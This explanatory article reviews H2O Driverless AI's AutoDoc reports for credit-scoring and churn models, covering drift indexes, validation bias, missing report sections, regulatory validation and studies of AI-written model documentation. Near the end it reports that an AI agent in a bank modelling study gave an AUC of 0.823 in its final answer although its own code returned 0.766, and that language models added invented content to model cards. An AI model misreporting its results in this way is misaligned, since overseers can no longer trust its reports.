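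The PSI is about 0.063. A common rule of thumb in credit scoring is that anything below 0.1 is a minor change, but here the high-risk group has grown by half, which a lender would want to know. The index also doesn't show the direction of the change, since a move from 40/30/30 to 50/30/20 would give the same 0.063. Nor does it measure whether the predictions are still accurate, because it doesn't use the outcomes.

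### The webinar's first sample report

The first Driverless AI report that Shekhar showed in June 2020 covers a bigger search, for a model that predicts whether a review is positive. Driverless AI started with four original features, tried 2,096 features over 41 rounds, and used 22 in the final model, all of them engineered.

Some of these features are impossible to understand from their names, so a reviewer will need the description the report gives beside each one. For example, "6_TxtTE" is the probability that the review is positive, as estimated by a small linear model from the review's words. The main model uses that estimate as a feature.

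The timings and model counts were as follows.

| Stage | Seconds | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data preparation | 12.86 | – |
| Model and feature tuning | 280 | 241 |
| Feature evolution | 1,021 | 720 |
| Final pipeline | 96 | 6 |
| Total | about 1,410 | 967 |

The transcript's "1.021 seconds" for feature evolution must mean about 1,021 seconds. The stages then add up to roughly 23 minutes 30 seconds, close to the stated total of 23 minutes 54 seconds. If feature evolution took 1.021 seconds, the stages would total only six and a half minutes, and the program would have trained 720 models in about a second.

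The final model blends two LightGBM models with weights of 0.66 and 0.33, presumably meaning two-thirds and one-third. If the first model gave a review a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.6, the blend would predict about 0.8. The program fitted each model on three different splits of the data, which would explain the six models in the last stage.

The model's AUC in five-fold cross-validation was 0.946, which means it ranked a positive review above a negative one about 95% of the time. The program had also used this validation data to choose among hundreds of candidates. The user supplied no test data, so the report has no test score for comparison.

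## Checking and completing a generated report

A generated report can look finished when important parts are missing, so a reviewer should look for gaps before studying the results.

The most obvious gap occurs when analysts resume an earlier experiment. They can start a new experiment with the old settings, restart from the last checkpoint (a saved intermediate state) or retrain only the final model. According to *Using AutoDoc*, AutoDoc supports all three from version 1.9.0 onwards. Version 1.7.1 did not support retraining, and earlier versions supported only the first option. In unsupported cases the program still produces a file, but its only text is "AutoDoc not yet supported for resumed experiments." A bank may still use models it built with those older versions, and if it files reports automatically, perhaps nobody has noticed that the report is missing.

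Custom components leave smaller gaps in the report. Driverless AI users can add their own code for models and for transformers, which compute features. The report on a custom model still has the standard scores and plots, but it may list the algorithm as "custom" and its documentation as "unavailable". A custom transformer's description appears as "None", which is easy to misread because in the credit-default sample, "None" in the transformer column means that the feature is an original column. The reviewer should ask whoever wrote the custom code for a copy of it and a description.

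Some useful tests may be switched off, such as the population stability index. *Experiment Documentation Settings* lists response rate plots as off by default too. These show the actual default rate in each tenth of the applicants, ranked by predicted risk. The full coefficient table for generalised linear models is also off by default. An insurer's actuary will want to see all the coefficients, because they are the weights on the model's features. *Experiment Documentation Settings* lists Shapley values as off by default, but the settings for version 1.10 list them as on, so the reviewer will have to check the report itself.

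The standalone AutoDoc leaves out whole sections in some situations, as *Introduction to H2O AutoDoc* explains. For example, it does this when the model is multiclass, meaning that it predicts one of three or more outcomes, such as repaid on time, repaid late or defaulted.

| Situation | What the report leaves out |
| --- | --- |
| Multiclass model | Partial dependence plots, population stability index, prediction statistics, and several charts that work only for yes/no outcomes |
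| Training data but no held-out data | Shift detection, population stability index, scores on held-out data |
| H2O-3 model with no data at all | Data overview, validation strategy, partial dependence plots, Shapley importance, prediction statistics, population stability index |

Reports on scikit-learn models never have a validation strategy section, because those models do not store that information. Analysts have to write the section themselves.

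### Weighing the evidence

The review model from Shekhar's webinar had a cross-validation AUC of 0.946. This is good evidence that the model ranks reviews much better than chance, since luck is very unlikely to raise a useless model's AUC from 0.5 to 0.946. It is weaker evidence that the model would score exactly 0.946 on new data, because Driverless AI had compared 961 models before building the final one and the user had supplied no test data.

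If 961 candidates were equally good and had independent errors, the best score would be about 3.2 standard deviations too high on average. If the standard deviation were 0.005, the true AUC would be about 0.93. Correlated errors reduce this bias, but the genetic algorithm also builds later candidates from the best earlier ones, so they can inherit features that happened to suit those validation rows. The standard deviation in the performance table measures how much the score varies between folds and doesn't account for the effect of choosing the best candidate. Freezing the model and scoring it once on new reviews avoids this problem.

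The credit sample is less of a concern. Driverless AI compared only 25 models, for which the same calculation gives about two standard deviations, or 0.02. The score actually dropped by 0.015 from validation to test data. Selection or chance alone could explain that drop, but a credit committee can use the test score of 0.767 without knowing which caused it.

A report can also accurately record a weak test. *H2O-3 Experiment* (2020), a sample from the standalone AutoDoc, documents a model that predicts churn, or which phone customers will leave. The shift check separated the training rows perfectly from the validation rows and from the test rows, with an AUC of 1.0 each time, using only the minutes each customer spent on daytime calls. Every customer in the training data had used at least 176.6 daytime minutes, so the validation and test customers had presumably used fewer.

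Daytime minutes and daytime charges were also the model's two most important features by Shapley value. They carry the same information, since the charge is 0.17 times the minutes. A model made of decision trees cannot distinguish values below the lowest one in its training data, so it would treat a customer with 20 daytime minutes like one with 176.6.

The report records all this properly. It gives population stability indexes of 0.29 for the validation data and 0.28 for the test data, both above its threshold of 0.25 for a "strong shift". The test AUC of 0.857 is a fair estimate for light callers. But a company that wants to score all its customers would have no performance estimate for new heavy callers, because the only figure for heavy callers (0.962) comes from the rows used to fit the model. A sound test would use a sample of all the customers the company intends to score, preferably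 from a later period.

The record itself needs checking too. The churn report has a validation confusion matrix with 110 correctly predicted departures, 49 false alarms and 76 misses. The text above it explains that the cut-off gives the highest possible F1 score on the validation data. From the matrix, F1 is

$$\frac{2\times110}{2\times110+49+76}=0.638$$

However, the performance table gives a validation F1 of 0.675, so if that score is right, the matrix can't have the best cut-off. The same report puts the settings for the model called XGBoost_3 under the heading "XGBOOST_1". *Driverless AI Experiment* also contradicts itself. Its methodology section explains why the program built no stacked ensemble, but its final model section describes a "StackedEnsemble". An analyst should resolve these errors before a committee relies on the document, though none of them proves that a model is bad.

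### What people have to add

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and its partners wrote that model development is "not purely a technical exercise", because the developer's judgment affects the design, inputs and assumptions. They added that effective development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose. Driverless AI has no record of that purpose or those judgments unless someone supplies them. The table compares the closest content in the credit sample with invented examples of what a bank's staff might write.

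| What is missing | Closest content in the sample | What a person might add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business purpose | The target column, "default payment next month" | We will use the predictions to choose which existing cardholders to call about a payment plan. We will not use them to accept or reject applicants. |
| Why the data suit the bank's customers | An assumption that the data are "representative of the data that will be seen when scoring" | The data cover cardholders who joined through our branches. A third of our customers now join through the app and are younger, so we tested the model on 2,000 of them separately. The results are attached. |
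| Why a choice was acceptable | Interpretability set to 7 | A less restricted model scored slightly higher, but our call staff could not explain its predictions to customers. |
| Limits on use | No equivalent | Do not use the model for business cards or for customers with less than six months of bills. |
| Approval | The user name of whoever chose the settings | The names of the model's owner, the independent validator and the committee that approved it, with dates and conditions. |

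The second row usually takes the most work. Unlike the generated sentence, the added explanation gives a reviewer something to dispute. If the analysts can't honestly write it, the bank should not use the model yet.

The sample also lists sex, marital status and age among the features, without comment. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act restricts how US lenders may use all three, so a US bank would have to justify those columns or remove them. The report lists 23 features, but the only component model with any weight has 22, so one of the listed features probably has no effect on the predictions. The report doesn't identify which one, so a reader can't tell whether the model uses sex.

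### Independent validation and monitoring

Even a complete report depends on the data and choices of the people who built the model. If the analysts in the loan example accidentally label loans repaid early as defaults, Driverless AI will fit and test the model on the wrong outcomes, and the tables in the report will still be consistent with one another. A reviewer would find the mistake only by checking the labels against the bank's loan records.

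An independent validator therefore has to examine evidence from outside the report. Under SR 26-2, validation generally comes before a model's first use. If a bank urgently needs the model sooner, sound practice is to explain its limitations to the people concerned and consider controls, such as limiting its use. H2O.ai has separate tools that can help. *H2O Sonar Model Validation Explainers* covers back-testing and tests for drift, calibration (the agreement between predicted and actual rates) and performance on segments of the data. Someone independent still has to choose the tests and decide whether the results are good enough.

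The report also covers only what was known when it was generated. If the bank generates it in January and starts lending through a mobile app in March, the report has no information about the new borrowers, whose defaults may take a year to appear. Monitoring means comparing predictions with actual defaults as they occur, and watching for changes in products, customers and markets.

### The case for automation

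H2O.ai could fairly reply that it never expected software to do all this. It could add that automation makes documents more consistent across projects and fills in the tables, which leaves analysts more time for the explanations only they can write.

There is fairly good evidence that AutoDoc reports have a consistent structure. H2O.ai generated the credit and churn samples ten months apart with different products, yet both have an overview followed by sections on the data, validation strategy, final model, alternatives and partial dependence. A reviewer who has read one can quickly find the same subject in the other. The drawback is that if a default setting hides a useful test, the test will be missing from every report.

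The evidence that AutoDoc saves time is much weaker, because it rests on H2O.ai's own figures. It is also unclear whether analysts would spend the saved time on judgment. In *Introduction to H2O AutoDoc*, H2O.ai suggests that a data scientist could use the time to "build additional models", each of which would need its own explanations and review.

### Research on automated documentation

In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) tested how well large language models can write model cards, which are structured documents covering subjects such as a machine-learning model's training data and intended use. They selected 48 models with long cards in English from the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

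In the first test, a language model had to rearrange each card to fit a standard template without changing its content. The median card kept 93.8% of its items of information, but the worst kept only 47.9%. The researchers found invented or misinterpreted content in 147 of 1,440 sections, or about 10%. The sections on intended users and on ethics had the most problems, each in 15 of the 48 cards. The language model often added groups of users, such as businesses and educators, that the original card had not mentioned.

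In the second test, a language model wrote new cards from each model's files and any associated research paper, without seeing the old card. A jury of language models checked the 34 sections of each card. It found no factual errors in 26 of the 48 cards and one to three incorrect sections in each of the others. In 60% of the errors, the text did not match the source it cited. These figures are rough because the researchers did not verify the jury's findings by hand, and one of the jurors, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also written the cards. The study used language models from 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer errors.

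These error rates do not apply to AutoDoc, which copies recorded values into a template, but another result from the study is relevant. Toma and colleagues regenerated the cards for the 26 models with a research paper, this time without the paper, and the section on why the developers had chosen their training data was empty in all 26. The remaining files contained settings and other technical details, much like the records of an experiment, but not the developers' reasons. The study did not measure whether generating the cards saved people time.

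The second study is closer to banking but less informative about documentation. Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan (2025), in *Agentic AI Systems Applied to Tasks in Financial Services*, built two teams of AI agents at the US card company Discover. One team built and documented models. The other checked the documents, rebuilt the models and tested them under changed conditions. A human expert assigned each task and corrected mistakes. The researchers tried both teams on three public datasets covering card fraud, card approvals and loan defaults.

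On 32,581 loans, the agents' model was 93.4% accurate, compared with 92.9% for H2O AutoML, an automated modelling tool in H2O-3. When the checking team altered the input data, accuracy fell to 79.1% and precision fell from 97.2% to 52.2%, so nearly half the loans the model flagged had not defaulted. A default AutoDoc report does not include this kind of stress test.

The agents still needed supervision. The first attempt at the stress test produced no results because the code never generated predictions from the model, and the expert had to point this out. The corrected code returned an AUC of 0.766 for the altered data, but the agent reported 0.823 in its final answer. That error remains in the published log, although the researchers wrote that they had carefully verified every output.

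The agent that reviewed the model's logic also approved its most important features, which included the loan's grade and interest rate. Lenders normally set both after judging how risky the borrower is. A human validator would want to know whether the bank will have the grade and rate when it uses the model, and whether the model's predictions mostly reproduce the lender's earlier judgment.

Okpala and colleagues did not test AutoDoc, and they used H2O AutoML only to compare predictions. They also did not measure how much time their agents saved. The agents checked the documents against an AI-generated modelling guide, so passing that check is not evidence that a document would satisfy a real bank's policy. The study shows that agents can run useful extra tests on a model with an expert watching them.

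### Summaries written by h2oGPT

Driverless AI has offered GPT summaries since August 2023, separate from AutoDoc's templates. According to *Driverless AI release blogs*, the summaries come through a connection to h2oGPT and can cover a dataset or an experiment. H2O.ai presented them as an easier way to explain and share complex results.

A template can insert the wrong value or an irrelevant paragraph, but unlike a language model, it can't make up a reason. A language model summarising the credit sample might write that late payments cause default, when the report shows only that the credit model relies on payment history. It might also combine correct numbers misleadingly, as in "The model is 81% accurate and catches 58% of defaulters", where the two figures are from the sample but probably come from different cut-offs.

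H2O.ai gave no error rate for the summaries when it announced them. A bank that uses a summary should label it as AI-generated and have an analyst trace every number and stated reason to the full report or a named person. The analyst should delete any sentence whose source they can't find.
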